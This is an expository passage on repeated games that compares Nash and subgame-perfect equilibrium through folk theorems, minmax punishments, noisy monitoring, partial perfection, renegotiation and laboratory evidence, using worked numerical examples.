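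That argument uses Friedman's threat of a permanent return to a stage-game equilibrium. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), the players make the threat more severe by choosing the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for the deviator. The paper is mainly about finite games. It proves that, if the game is long enough, a suitable scheme of deposits and final payments makes these strategies subgame-perfect even though the players know which period is the last.

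The two payoff sets can coincide and still be small. At δ = 0.2, the only equilibrium payoffs in Ann and Bob's game are 1 each under either condition. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) gives an example from Forges, Mertens and Neyman in which greater patience does not enlarge the sets. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann gets 1 if they match, and Bob gets 1 if they differ. Carol makes no choice and gets 1 only if both choose tails. In every equilibrium, Ann and Bob toss fair coins in every period, so Carol gets ¼. A payoff of ½ for each of the three is feasible, but no equilibrium of either kind comes near it for any δ. The folk theorem does not apply because Ann and Bob cannot both get more than their minmax payoffs of ½.

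### When punishing costs more than being punished

Holding a player to the minmax payoff is often expensive for the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate this with a game in which D hurts both players:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Ann plays D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player's minmax payoff is 0. Bob holds Ann to this payoff by playing D. She replies with C, which gives him −2 in every period.

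Suppose a public signal tells both players to play C with probability ¾ and D with probability ¼, giving each an average payoff of ½. Both would prefer permanent C, but the folk theorem implies that patient players can sustain this arrangement. Players are tempted to deviate when the signal calls for D, because a player who switches to C gets 0 instead of −1.

An obvious way to make the punishment credible is to threaten anyone who fails to punish with a longer punishment. With δ = 0.99, the lengths work out as follows:

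- Bob must punish Ann's deviation for at least 3 periods to make it unprofitable.
- If Bob refuses, he gets 1 instead of −2 in the first of those periods. Ann must then be ready to punish him for at least 18 periods.
- To make Ann carry out those 18 periods, Bob must threaten her with at least 187.
- No threat could make Bob carry out 187 periods. Even if refusing meant getting 0 forever afterwards, he would accept at most 21 periods of −2.

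Players who do not discount could continue this sequence forever, with each punishment a little more than five times as long as the one before. For every discount factor δ below 1, the sequence eventually breaks down, and a higher δ only postpones the breakdown to a later step.

Fudenberg and Maskin's remedy for two players is mutual minmaxing. After any deviation, both players minmax each other for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original path. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment restarts. Here one period is enough, so both play D once, and the punishment is worth −(1−δ) + ½δ = 1.5δ − 1 to each of them. A player who switches to C gets 0 now and faces the punishment next, which is worth δ(1.5δ − 1). Switching is no improvement if 1.5δ − 1 ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 2/3.

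The comparison is the same when the signal calls for D on the original path, so the profile is subgame-perfect whenever δ ≥ 2/3. No Nash equilibrium can sustain the arrangement if δ < 2/3, because a player told to play D could do better by securing 0 forever.

In general, the punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but not so long that its value, including payoffs after play returns to the path, falls below the minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a suitable length exists for high δ. This proves the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium in every two-player game: sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible pair of payoffs strictly above their minmax payoffs.

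### Punishments worth exactly the minmax payoff

The folk theorem describes what happens as δ approaches 1. Three theorems in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* prove the stronger result that the two payoff sets are identical for every δ above some threshold below 1. The proof of each theorem constructs the equilibria that the lemma requires.

| | Players | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
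| Theorem 1 | Any number | The minmax punishments involve no randomisation, and every punisher gets more than their own minmax payoff while punishing |
| Theorem 2 | Any number | The list of minmax payoffs lies in the interior of the feasible set, and every player has an action that would give them less than the minmax payoff while the others minmax them |
| Theorem 3 | Two | The feasible payoffs all lie on one line |

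Punishers need no reward under the conditions of Theorem 1. The others minmax Ann in every period, and she plays her best response, so she has no reason to deviate. If a punisher deviates, the others minmax that player instead. Suppose Bob's payoff exceeds his minmax payoff by 1 when he punishes, and by at most 5 in any period. He complies if 1 ≥ 5(1−δ), or δ ≥ 0.8.

Theorem 2 covers games in which punishing a player lowers the punishers' own payoffs. Its punishments have two phases. In the punishment phase, the others minmax Ann, and she takes an action that gives her even less than her minmax payoff. In the reward phase, everyone gets more than their minmax payoff, and the punishers get enough to make up for what they lost. After each period of punishment, a public signal determines whether the reward phase begins. The probability that it begins is set so that the whole sequence is worth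 exactly the minmax payoff to Ann. If she switches to her best response during the punishment phase, she gets her minmax payoff in that period and the sequence restarts, which is worth the same to her.

Burkov and Chaib-draa's altered prisoner's dilemma meets these conditions. Mutual grim trigger is not subgame-perfect in this game for any δ, because Bob would do better by cooperating than by carrying out his threat.

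| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, −1 | 0, −2 |

Bob's minmax payoff is −1, and he gets exactly that in the stage-game equilibrium, in which Ann defects and he cooperates. Ann's is 0. To hold her to it, the players have Ann cooperate while Bob defects, which gives her −1 and him 3. After each such period, they switch to permanent cooperation with probability p and otherwise repeat the punishment. Ann's value is 0 if

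−(1−δ) + 2δp = 0, or p = (1−δ)/(2δ).

This is a valid probability when δ ≥ 1/3. With δ = 0.9, it is about 0.056, so the punishment lasts 18 periods on average. Bob is willing to carry it out because 3 is the most he can get.

Permanent cooperation is now subgame-perfect, so grim trigger failed only because of its threat. If Ann defects, she gets 3 once and then 0 on average, which is no better than the 2 she gets from cooperating when δ ≥ 1/3. If Bob defects, the players repeat the stage-game equilibrium forever, which deters him when δ ≥ 1/4. For every δ ≥ 1/3, each player therefore has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives them exactly their minmax payoff, and by the lemma the two payoff sets are the same.

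The public signal is convenient but not essential. In another version of the 1990 proof, the punishment lasts a fixed number of periods and the players adjust the reward phase to make the total payoff exactly right.

Theorem 3 covers two kinds of game. If the line slopes downward, one player's gain is the other's loss, and repeating the stage-game equilibrium gives both players their minmax payoffs. If the line slopes upward, the players have identical payoffs after rescaling, and both can accept a bad outcome now in return for a good one later, much as in the thermostat game.

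### The worst equilibrium

Sometimes no subgame-perfect equilibrium holds a player to the minmax payoff. In the game "Destroy the World", for example, Bob can hold Ann to 0 only by playing R, which gives him −10. If Bob plays L, each gets 5 when Ann plays U, but Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 2 when she plays D. A Nash equilibrium can sustain U and L forever if δ is at least 1/6.

Bob can secure 2 in every period by playing L. If he plays R, he gets −10 now and at most 5 in every later period, so he will play R only if −10(1−δ) + 5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.8. When δ < 0.8, he plays L after every history in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ann then faces no threat of R, so she always plays D. For 1/6 ≤ δ < 0.8, the Nash condition allows payoffs of 5 each, while subgame perfection allows only 6 for Ann and 2 for Bob.

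More patience makes the threat against Ann credible, but it cannot make the threat as harsh as her minmax payoff of 0. After every history, Bob must expect at least 2, and every feasible payoff pair that gives Bob at least 2 gives Ann at least 4. The lemma therefore doesn't apply to this game at any δ.

Abreu addresses such cases by proving that each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. Moving to it is the harshest credible threat against that player, so this threat can sustain any path that some pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium sustains. In the test for a path, the payoff from this worst equilibrium replaces the minmax payoff.

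It follows that players never need complicated threats. With n players, n + 1 paths are enough: one to follow at the start and one punishment for each player, which begins again if that player deviates from it. In "Destroy the World" with δ = 0.8, the three paths are:

- At the start, Ann plays U and Bob plays L forever.
- If Ann deviates, she plays D and Bob plays R for one period, and then they play U and L forever. This is worth 4 to her and 2 to him.
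- If Bob deviates, they play D and L forever, which is worth 2 to him.

Ann would get 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4 by deviating from the first path, which is less than the 5 she gets by following it. Bob gets 2 whether he punishes her or refuses, so he has no incentive to refuse.

Abreu remarks that players who discount have no need to make "the punishment fit the crime". The punishment is the same whatever the size or timing of the deviation. By contrast, the escalating punishments for players who do not discount depend on the whole sequence of earlier deviations.

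### Three or more players

Mutual minmaxing does not extend to games with more than two players, because there may be no combination of actions that minmaxes everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the punishers. They require the feasible set to have full dimension, which means it has as many dimensions as there are players. Any payoff list in the interior of such a set can then be adjusted to raise or lower one player's payoff slightly without changing anyone else's.

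Their strategies have three phases, which Manea sets out one inequality at a time. Suppose each player has a minmax payoff of 1 and a target payoff of 3, and can get at most 6 in any period.

- The players start on the target path.
- If Ann deviates, the others minmax her for T periods.
- Afterwards, Ann gets 2 in every period and everyone else gets 2.5.

If anyone deviates later, including a punisher, the others then minmax that player for T periods. T must be long enough to deter deviations in the last phase. Ann could gain at most 4 there and would then lose 1 in each period of punishment, so T = 5 is enough if she is patient.

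The extra 0.5 motivates the punishers. Suppose punishing Ann gives Bob −10 in each of the five periods. Afterwards he gets 2.5 forever, whereas he would end up with 2 forever if he refused to punish her. The permanent gain outweighs the temporary loss once δ reaches about 0.992. A smaller bonus or a larger loss from punishing would require a higher δ, but some δ below 1 always suffices.

### Three players who want to match

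Without full dimension, the subgame-perfect folk theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails. All three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, because the other two can prevent a match by choosing differently from each other. Every payoff from 0 to 1 is feasible, but all three players always get the same payoff, so the feasible set is a line segment in three-dimensional space.

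No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than ¼, however patient they are. To prove this, let α be the greatest lower bound on subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs, and consider the first period of any such equilibrium. Each player chooses heads with some probability. Either at least two of these probabilities are at least ½, or at least two are at most ½. Suppose Ann's and Bob's are both at least ½. If Carol chooses heads, all three match with probability at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

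The continuation play is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it gives each player at least α. Carol can therefore secure at least (1−δ)/4 + δα, and her equilibrium payoff cannot be lower. Since the players' payoffs are identical, the same bound holds for all of them in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Hence α ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δα, which simplifies to α ≥ ¼. The bound is tight because the players get exactly ¼ if they all toss fair coins in every period.

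A Nash equilibrium can give them much less. With δ = 0.9, suppose Ann and Bob choose heads and Carol chooses tails for 21 periods, and then all three choose heads forever. If one player deviates, the other two choose differently from each other in every later period, so the deviator gets 0 in those periods. If no one deviates, everyone gets 0 for 21 periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.109.

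In the first 21 periods, only Carol can produce a match by switching alone. If she switches to heads, she gets 1 once and 0 forever after, which is worth 0.1. Following the path is worth 0.109 at the start and more in every later period, as the matching phase gets closer. Once that phase begins, nobody can improve on a payoff of 1. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium. It would not be one with 22 periods of mismatching, because following the path would then be worth only 0.9²², or about 0.098, at the start.

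The threat fails subgame perfection because the punishers suffer exactly as much as the deviator. Suppose Ann and Bob are supposed to choose differently forever to punish Carol. Her choice always matches one of theirs, so the other could make all three choices match by switching. Any reward for not switching would go equally to Carol.

| δ | Longest mismatch in such a Nash equilibrium | Payoff | Lowest subgame-perfect payoff |
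|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 periods | 0.210 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 21 periods | 0.109 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 458 periods | 0.010 | 0.25 |

In this game, the two payoff sets differ more as players become more patient, because patient players will tolerate a longer mismatch before they are willing to trigger the punishment. In most games, greater patience makes the two sets more similar.

The result depends on the same three people playing forever. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) uses this stage game in a model of overlapping generations, in which new players replace old ones at staggered times. Because players live through different periods, their lifetime payoffs can differ even though their stage payoffs are always equal. With discounting over a lifetime, the feasible set is therefore three-dimensional.

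### Weaker conditions on the payoffs

Abreu and colleagues weaken the folk theorem's full-dimension condition to require only that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players have equivalent payoffs if one's payoffs always equal the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. If three people divide $3 among themselves in every period, the feasible set has only two dimensions, because the first two shares determine the third. But no two of them have equivalent payoffs, so the folk theorem still holds.

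The weaker condition suffices because the players do not have to reward everyone independently. They need only one payoff list per player, which that player likes less than the other players' lists. If the target is $1 each, Ann's list could give her $0.80 and Bob and Carol $1.10 each, with Bob's and Carol's lists built the same way. A punisher who refuses to cooperate drops from $1.10 to $0.80. In their proof, Abreu and colleagues also correct a small error in the 1986 construction, which overlooked targets on the lower boundary of the feasible set.

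In games where no two players can be held to their minmax payoffs at the same time, the new condition is also necessary. In other games, players with equivalent payoffs need not be a problem if a single combination of actions can hold all of them to their minmax payoffs at once. This is possible in the thermostat game. In the matching game, when Ann and Bob choose heads and Carol chooses tails, Ann and Bob are at their minmax payoffs, but Carol is not, since she could produce a match by switching to heads.

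Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, dispenses with such conditions by changing the lower bound on payoffs. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give his definition:

effective minmax payoff of player i = min over action profiles of [ max over deviations by any one player whose payoffs are equivalent to i's, of i's stage payoff ].

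Under the ordinary minmax payoff, only Ann can respond to her punishment. Under the effective minmax payoff, any player who shares her interests can also respond, because that player gains by raising her payoff. The two minmax payoffs are equal if no other player has payoffs equivalent to Ann's. In the matching game, the lowest possible payoff from the best deviation is ¼, which occurs when all three players toss coins. The effective minmax payoff is therefore ¼, while the ordinary one is 0.

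Benoît and Krishna show that, as δ approaches 1, the subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs fill the part of the feasible set at or above the effective minmax payoffs. For Nash equilibrium, the bound is the ordinary minmax payoff, so any difference between the two conditions that remains as δ approaches 1 comes from the difference between these bounds. In the matching game with a public signal, the subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs are exactly those from ¼ to 1 at every δ, because the players can use the signal once, at the start, to choose between tossing coins forever and matching forever.

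*A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extends the idea to stage games in which the players do not all move at the same time. The order of moves can change the answer. Suppose that in each period Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Carol, and each sees the earlier choices. Let α again be the greatest lower bound on subgame-perfect payoffs. If Bob copies Ann, Carol can complete the match and secure (1−δ) + δα for everyone. Bob knows this, so he can secure the same amount whatever Ann chose. Therefore α ≥ (1−δ) + δα, which gives α = 1, so the players match in every period for every δ.

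### Punishers who must randomise

Minmaxing a player sometimes requires the punishers to randomise, but the other players see only the resulting action. A punisher could therefore choose whichever action gives the highest payoff without being detected. Fudenberg and Maskin prevent this by making each punisher's later reward depend on the actions taken during the punishment. A punisher who happened to take an action with a lower payoff gets a reward that is larger by just enough to make the punisher indifferent between the actions.

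If an action lowers Bob's payoff today by 1, his average payoff from tomorrow onward must rise by (1−δ)/δ to compensate him. That is about 0.111 when δ = 0.9 and 0.053 when δ = 0.95. A reward that leaves him indifferent when δ = 0.9 would make him strictly prefer the action when δ = 0.95.

Cavounidis and colleagues, who look for equilibria that hold for all sufficiently high discount factors, prove that Bob can randomise only between actions that give him the same payoff today, whatever the future rewards. To randomise between two actions, he must be indifferent between them for every δ in some interval. The difference between their discounted payoffs is a power series in δ that equals zero throughout the interval, so all its coefficients are zero, including the first, which is the difference in today's payoffs.

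This restriction weakens some punishments. In one example from Cavounidis and colleagues, the harshest punishment of the first player holds her to ½, but it requires the second player to mix two actions, one of which always gives him a higher payoff than the other. If he may mix only actions that give him the same payoff in the current period, he can hold her to ¾, and without mixing he can hold her only to 1. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium with this modified minmax payoff in place of the usual one, provided the set of payoffs above the new bounds has full dimension.

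All these constructions also assume that everyone can see who deviated. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) studies which networks of players allow a folk theorem when a player may have to guess whether anyone has deviated. Subgame perfection rules out little in this setting, because a player who does not know the history may never be at the start of a subgame. The paper uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal given explicit beliefs about what has happened.

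## Whether optimality off the path should be required

Subgame perfection often rules out strategies without ruling out any payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that it allows the same payoffs as Nash equilibrium in many games if the players are patient enough. The choice between the two conditions still matters in other games, such as the three-player matching game, and it matters to anyone who wants to know how players would respond to an unexpected action.

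### Threats, plans and beliefs

The case for subgame perfection is that a threat should deter Ann only if Bob would carry it out. In "Destroy the World", she knows he would lose by carrying it out, but the Nash condition allows the threat anyway. In *Not just an empty threat*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman move from approximate Nash equilibria to subgame-perfect ones because, they say, Nash equilibrium is weak in such games.

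The argument for requiring only Nash equilibrium is that nobody observes how Bob would respond to a defection that never happens. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading that part of his strategy as only Ann's belief about what he would do. On this reading, two profiles with the same path differ only in the players' beliefs about events that never occur, and an economist with a complete record of play could not tell them apart.

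But Ann needs some reason to believe Bob's threat. Under subgame perfection, as Spiegler (2005) describes in *Testing threats in repeated games*, her reason is that it would have been optimal for Bob to carry out the threat if she had tested it. The Nash condition lets her believe the threat without any reason, even when Bob's payoffs give her a reason not to.

This justification relies on the questionable assumption that Bob will still act rationally, with the payoffs Ann thinks he has, after someone has done something the theory ruled out. In the chain-store example from *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a store faces one rival in each of 20 markets, in turn. It gains nothing by fighting in the last market, so a reputation for fighting is worthless in the 19th, and so on back to the first. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the store never fights. Even if the store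 has fought the first ten rivals, subgame perfection still requires the eleventh to enter, regardless of that record.

Small doubts about payoffs can also make a rejected threat credible. Suppose one rival in a thousand is so weak that the store would profit by fighting it, and these weak rivals always enter. If ordinary rivals expect a fight, they stay out. Any rival that enters is then weak, so the store fights it, as the ordinary rivals expected. An analyst who can reject an outcome only by being certain of the payoffs therefore has weak grounds for rejecting it. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine made this kind of criticism of several refinements of Nash equilibrium, and Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) discuss it.

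The criticism justifies only some threats, though. It works for the store because entry reveals something about the rival that makes fighting worthwhile. In "Destroy the World", Ann's deviation would have to convince Bob that losing 10 in every period was now in his interest, and it is hard to think of a reason why it would.

### When observation is noisy

Much of the disagreement disappears if players sometimes misread each other's actions. Suppose Ann and Bob see only a public report after each period, which names an action for each of them. Each entry is wrong with probability 1%, independently of the other. The table now shows average payoffs, and the players learn nothing from the payoffs they actually receive beyond what is in the report.

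Even when both cooperate, the report shows in about one period in a hundred that Ann alone defected. Under naive grim trigger, Bob then defects forever, while Ann's strategy ignores reports about herself, so she cooperates. She would gain at least 2(1−δ) by defecting. This history now has positive probability when both follow the profile, so the Nash condition applies to it, and mutual naive grim trigger is no longer a Nash equilibrium for any δ. With δ = 0.9, correcting her plan after such a report in period 0 raises Ann's expected payoff at the start of the game by only about 0.002, but any positive gain is enough to rule out a Nash equilibrium.

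Mutual grim trigger remains an equilibrium. With δ = 0.9, it gives each player about 2.70 instead of 3, because a false report eventually ends cooperation, but defecting at the start gives only 1.32.

To state the general result, we need a substitute for subgame perfection. Ann knows her own actions but Bob doesn't, so in general no subgame starts after period 0. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) explains that the idea behind subgame perfection still works for public strategies, which depend only on past reports. A perfect public equilibrium is a profile of public strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of reports. Mailath and Morris (2006) note that these equilibria are relatively easy to check.

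A public signal has full support if every possible report has positive probability after every combination of actions. With finitely many actions and reports, two results follow:

- Every Nash equilibrium in public strategies is a perfect public equilibrium.
- Every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies has the same outcome as some perfect public equilibrium.

The first holds because every sequence of reports has positive probability, and a Nash equilibrium is optimal after every such sequence. The second holds because a player who follows a pure strategy can work out her own past actions from the reports. We can therefore replace her strategy with a public one that prescribes the same actions, and the others cannot tell the difference.

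Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001) prove a two-period version in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. They start from sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be optimal after everything she might have done and seen, given her beliefs about what the others have done and seen. If Ann departs from her strategy in the first period, she must still expect Bob to respond to the report as planned, because no report can prove that she deviated. Whatever was optimal for her after that report is therefore still optimal.

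The same reasoning applies when players randomise or see private signals, as long as every combination of signals is always possible. From Ann's point of view, the only histories with probability zero are those in which she has departed from her own strategy. We can replace her plans after those histories with best replies without changing anyone else's incentives, because nobody else knows she has departed. Every Nash equilibrium outcome is therefore also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

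Full support is essential. If defections sometimes go unreported but are never falsely reported, a report of defection never occurs while both players cooperate, so threats that nobody would carry out are possible again.

Noise also allows a kind of punishment that raises no question of credibility, because the punisher doesn't know he is punishing. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, two players play twice. In the first period, they choose actions that give them 10 each, and the second player picks between two versions of his action by tossing a coin. The first player could get 11 by deviating. The public signal reveals the coin toss if she deviates and is unrelated to it otherwise. The second player bases his next action on both the signal and the toss, so that a deviation always leads him to the action that is bad for her, and she gets 1 in the second period instead of an average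 of 3. He sees nothing unusual and has no reason to change his action.

### Optimality after likely histories

The result for full support applies even to a history with probability one in a billion. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this. Its players agree on lotteries over actions but see only the actions drawn, so they cannot tell at once whether someone has switched to another lottery. They test statistically whether each player's record fits the agreed lottery, and punish permanently once the evidence against a player is strong enough. Anti-doping agencies similarly test whether an athlete's blood values over time fit natural variation.

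Capitaine and colleagues compare two ways of testing whether players keep to an agreement. A continuous test limits the probability that players who comply will ever trigger a punishment, but it gives an approximate Nash equilibrium only if players who deviate must use the same lottery in every period. Testing separate batches of periods deters all kinds of deviation and gives approximate subgame perfection, but it doesn't limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole game.

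Players must also be more patient when detection is slow. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, the agreement yields 0.6, punishment yields 0.2, and the continuous test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. By their formula, δ must be at least 0.54 if detection takes one period and about 0.97 if it takes 20.

Capitaine and colleagues' version of subgame perfection requires near-optimality only after a set of histories that is likely under the equilibrium, say with probability 99% in each period. They write that raising this probability to 100% restores the usual requirement of optimality after every history. But a set with probability 100% can still leave out every history that the equilibrium strategies rule out. If near-optimality is also tightened to exact optimality, the requirement reduces to the Nash condition.

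Theorists have also strengthened the requirement. When players see private signals, Ann usually has to guess what Bob has seen, but in a belief-free equilibrium her plan is optimal whatever he has seen. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) shows that when people in a large population play such an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, a small group who defect whenever defection is one of their optimal actions will do better than the rest and take over. A group who always defect can then replace them. The only belief-free equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma that survive such invasions are those in which everyone defects.

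### Optimality after a few deviations

A history with one deviation seems more relevant than a history with fifty. Kalai and Neme (1992), in *The Strength of a Little Perfection*, introduced a measure of partial subgame perfection based on this idea. At level k, the profile must be a Nash equilibrium after every history with at most k deviations. Level 0 is the Nash condition, and subgame perfection requires every level.

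The escalating punishments from the game in which D hurts both players fall in between. With δ = 0.99, the players would carry out the first two, which last 3 and 18 periods, but not the third. The scheme therefore passes at level 2 and fails at level 3.

Mutual tit-for-tat already fails at level 1, for a reason that applies to all reactive strategies, meaning those that respond to the opponent's actions and ignore one's own. After Ann defects alone, her strategy carries on as if she had cooperated. Bob could therefore still get his payoff from the original path by ignoring the defection, and since that path was his best reply to her strategy, he cannot get more. So he is willing to punish her only if punishing gives him the same payoff. In Ann and Bob's game, punishing always gives him less when mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium.

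Kalai and Neme conclude that theorists who study perfection should use machines that also respond to their owner's actions. Grim trigger is such a machine and naive grim trigger is not.

A little perfection also solves a problem with unused threats. Suppose players prefer the simpler of two strategies that give the same payoff. Grim trigger needs two states, but if both players cooperate forever, Bob never uses the defecting state. He could switch to always cooperating, which needs only one state and gives him the same payoff. Ann would then defect. Mutual grim trigger is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even if the preference for simplicity is very slight. Abreu and Rubinstein had found that such preferences greatly reduce the set of equilibrium payoffs.

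Kalai and Neme show that this reduction disappears with any level of perfection above zero. If Bob's plan must be optimal after even one deviation, he has a reason to keep a state for that event. Neme (1993), in *Little Perfection and Complexity*, proves a full folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma in which complexity includes the rules for moving between states, provided the players consider their payoffs off the path before they try to reduce complexity. This is a better argument for requiring some optimality off the path than the usual appeal to rationality, because it shows that the plain Nash condition depends on players having no reason to avoid the complexity of maintaining threats.

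Kalai (2020), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, counts defectors instead of deviations. The defection index of an equilibrium is the smallest number of players whose defection could give another player a reason to defect. In one example, three Democrats and five Republicans each choose E or F, and each player's payoff is the number of people in the other party who choose differently. If all the Democrats choose F and all the Republicans choose E, one defector doesn't change anyone else's best choice. If two Democrats switch to E, every Republican prefers F, so the index is 2. A Nash equilibrium needs an index of only 1, so it may collapse if one player does something unexpected.

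### Threats that players test

Spiegler instead requires players to see a threat before they act on it. He imagines a national leader who wants to fight a hostile neighbour and has to convince the public that a softer policy would fail. The most persuasive way to do this is to try the softer policy first.

In his Nash equilibrium with tests, each player's strategy is a machine. If Ann gives up an immediate gain because she fears the response, she must have taken that gain the first time she could. After an introductory phase, the players settle into a repeating pattern in which both play best replies. The table shows one of his examples, applied to Ann and Bob's game.

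| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | D | D | D | C | D | C |
| Bob | D | C | D | D | D | C |

Ann defects in period 1, while Bob cooperates, to see what he will do. He defects until she has cooperated once, in period 3, and then once more. Bob also uses that period to test her, and she defects in period 4. By period 5, each has seen the other punish a defection, and they cooperate from then on. With δ = 0.9, the tests reduce Ann's average payoff from 3 to about 2.31 and Bob's to about 2.22. Spiegler proves that sufficiently patient players in games like this one need at least five periods of testing before permanent cooperation.

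Grim trigger cannot lead to cooperation under this requirement, because the first test sets off a permanent punishment. More surprisingly, strategies that punish for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperation also fail. The two players' tests come so close together that one player has to give up an immediate gain during a punishment, even though nothing he does will affect how the punishment proceeds.

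The requirement also removes some equilibria that subgame perfection allows. If the stage game has a single equilibrium, and both players prefer it to any other outcome, they can only repeat it. A two-player version of the thermostat game has this structure, so both players would always choose 30. Ann could never show that a high setting was necessary, because she could test the threat only by turning her dial down.

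Spiegler's concept is not a refinement of Nash equilibrium, because the tests lower a player's payoff and a player who was sure of the threat would skip them. It suits players who must justify themselves to someone else. It might also suit players who are unsure of their opponent's strategy and use the tests as a simple way to experiment.

### What players can learn

Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) examines what players come to believe from experience alone. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies that do not rule out the truth, updates them by the rules of probability, and always plays a best reply given those beliefs. The players eventually predict the actual course of play almost perfectly, and their behaviour comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

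Players who have learned what happens on the path can still be wrong about what would happen off it. Suppose Ann and Bob always cooperate, each believing that the other follows grim trigger, but neither would actually punish a defection. Since neither defects, neither discovers the mistake. Their actual strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies they attribute to each other are, and both pairs produce the same path. Learning therefore supports the Nash condition as a description of what happens, but not the requirement that strategies be optimal after histories that never occur.

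Patient players might experiment, however, rather than rely only on what they happen to see. Ann could defect once to learn what Bob does. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) studies how far such experiments go, using a law from the Code of Hammurabi. A person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took his house, but if he survived, the accuser was put to death.

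The system relied on the false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown. According to the article, a simpler belief that lightning strikes criminals would deter crime just as well while it lasted, but young people would commit a few crimes, notice that lightning didn't strike, and stop believing it. The belief about the river is harder to disprove. Young criminals who test the law find that people do accuse them and that they often drown. Only an accuser could discover that the innocent drown just as often, and a false accusation is a risky way to learn something of little future use, since crime is rare and accusers seldom get to act.

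The article's subgame-confirmed equilibrium captures this and lies between the two main conditions. The profile must be a Nash equilibrium, and players must have correct beliefs about what happens after any single deviation. They may be wrong about what would follow a second one.

A game in which three players move in turn shows the difference. Each player can either pass or stop the game. A player who stops it gets 1 and the others get 0. If all three pass, everyone gets 2, and this is the only subgame-perfect outcome. But suppose the first two players would stop and the third would pass. The first player stops because she correctly expects that the second would stop if she passed. If the second player ever got to move, he would stop and never learn that the third would have passed.

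The formal results cover finite games in which nobody moves more than once along any path, so they do not apply directly to Ann and Bob. But they suggest that players would learn from experience that a threat is empty much sooner if it is aimed at a single defection than if it is aimed at someone who refuses to punish.

### Renegotiation

Subgame perfection may also be too weak. Farrell and Maskin's weak renegotiation-proofness excludes mutual grim trigger, because after a defection both players would rather return to cooperation than carry out the punishment. If Ann expects them to return to cooperation, the threat of punishment no longer deters her from defecting.

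Requiring optimality off the path doesn't exclude cooperation. Suppose a player who defects alone must do penance by cooperating once while the other defects, after which both return to cooperation. If Ann does penance, her continuation payoff is 4δ − 1 and Bob's is 4 − δ. With δ = 0.9, these are 2.6 and 3.1. Bob does better than under mutual cooperation, so he would refuse to call off the punishment.

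If Ann refuses penance, she gets 1 now and faces the same penance next period. She therefore accepts if her payoff from accepting, 4δ − 1, is at least 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. This also makes the original defection unprofitable, which requires only δ ≥ 1/4. The profile is therefore subgame-perfect and weakly renegotiation-proof whenever δ ≥ 1/2. Of the two profiles, only grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2.

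Whether to require this much depends on whether the players can talk after a deviation and would trust each other if they did. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) applies the idea to a repeated communication game in which, each round, one player learns something and sends a message to the other, who then acts. The article assumes, for simplicity, that after each round the players see each other's strategies for that round, including any randomization, so neither can pass off a deviation as chance.

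### How people play

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on which condition describes people better. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette had students play prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability ½ or ¾. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48 each, depending on the session. The formulas for grim trigger and tit-for-tat give these thresholds:

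| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Grim trigger is subgame-perfect from | Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium from | Tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.90 | Never |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Never |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Never |

Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated which strategies best explained the students' choices and found that always defect and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the play. In a later experiment, they asked participants to design strategies to play in their place, and tit-for-tat and grim trigger were again among the common choices.

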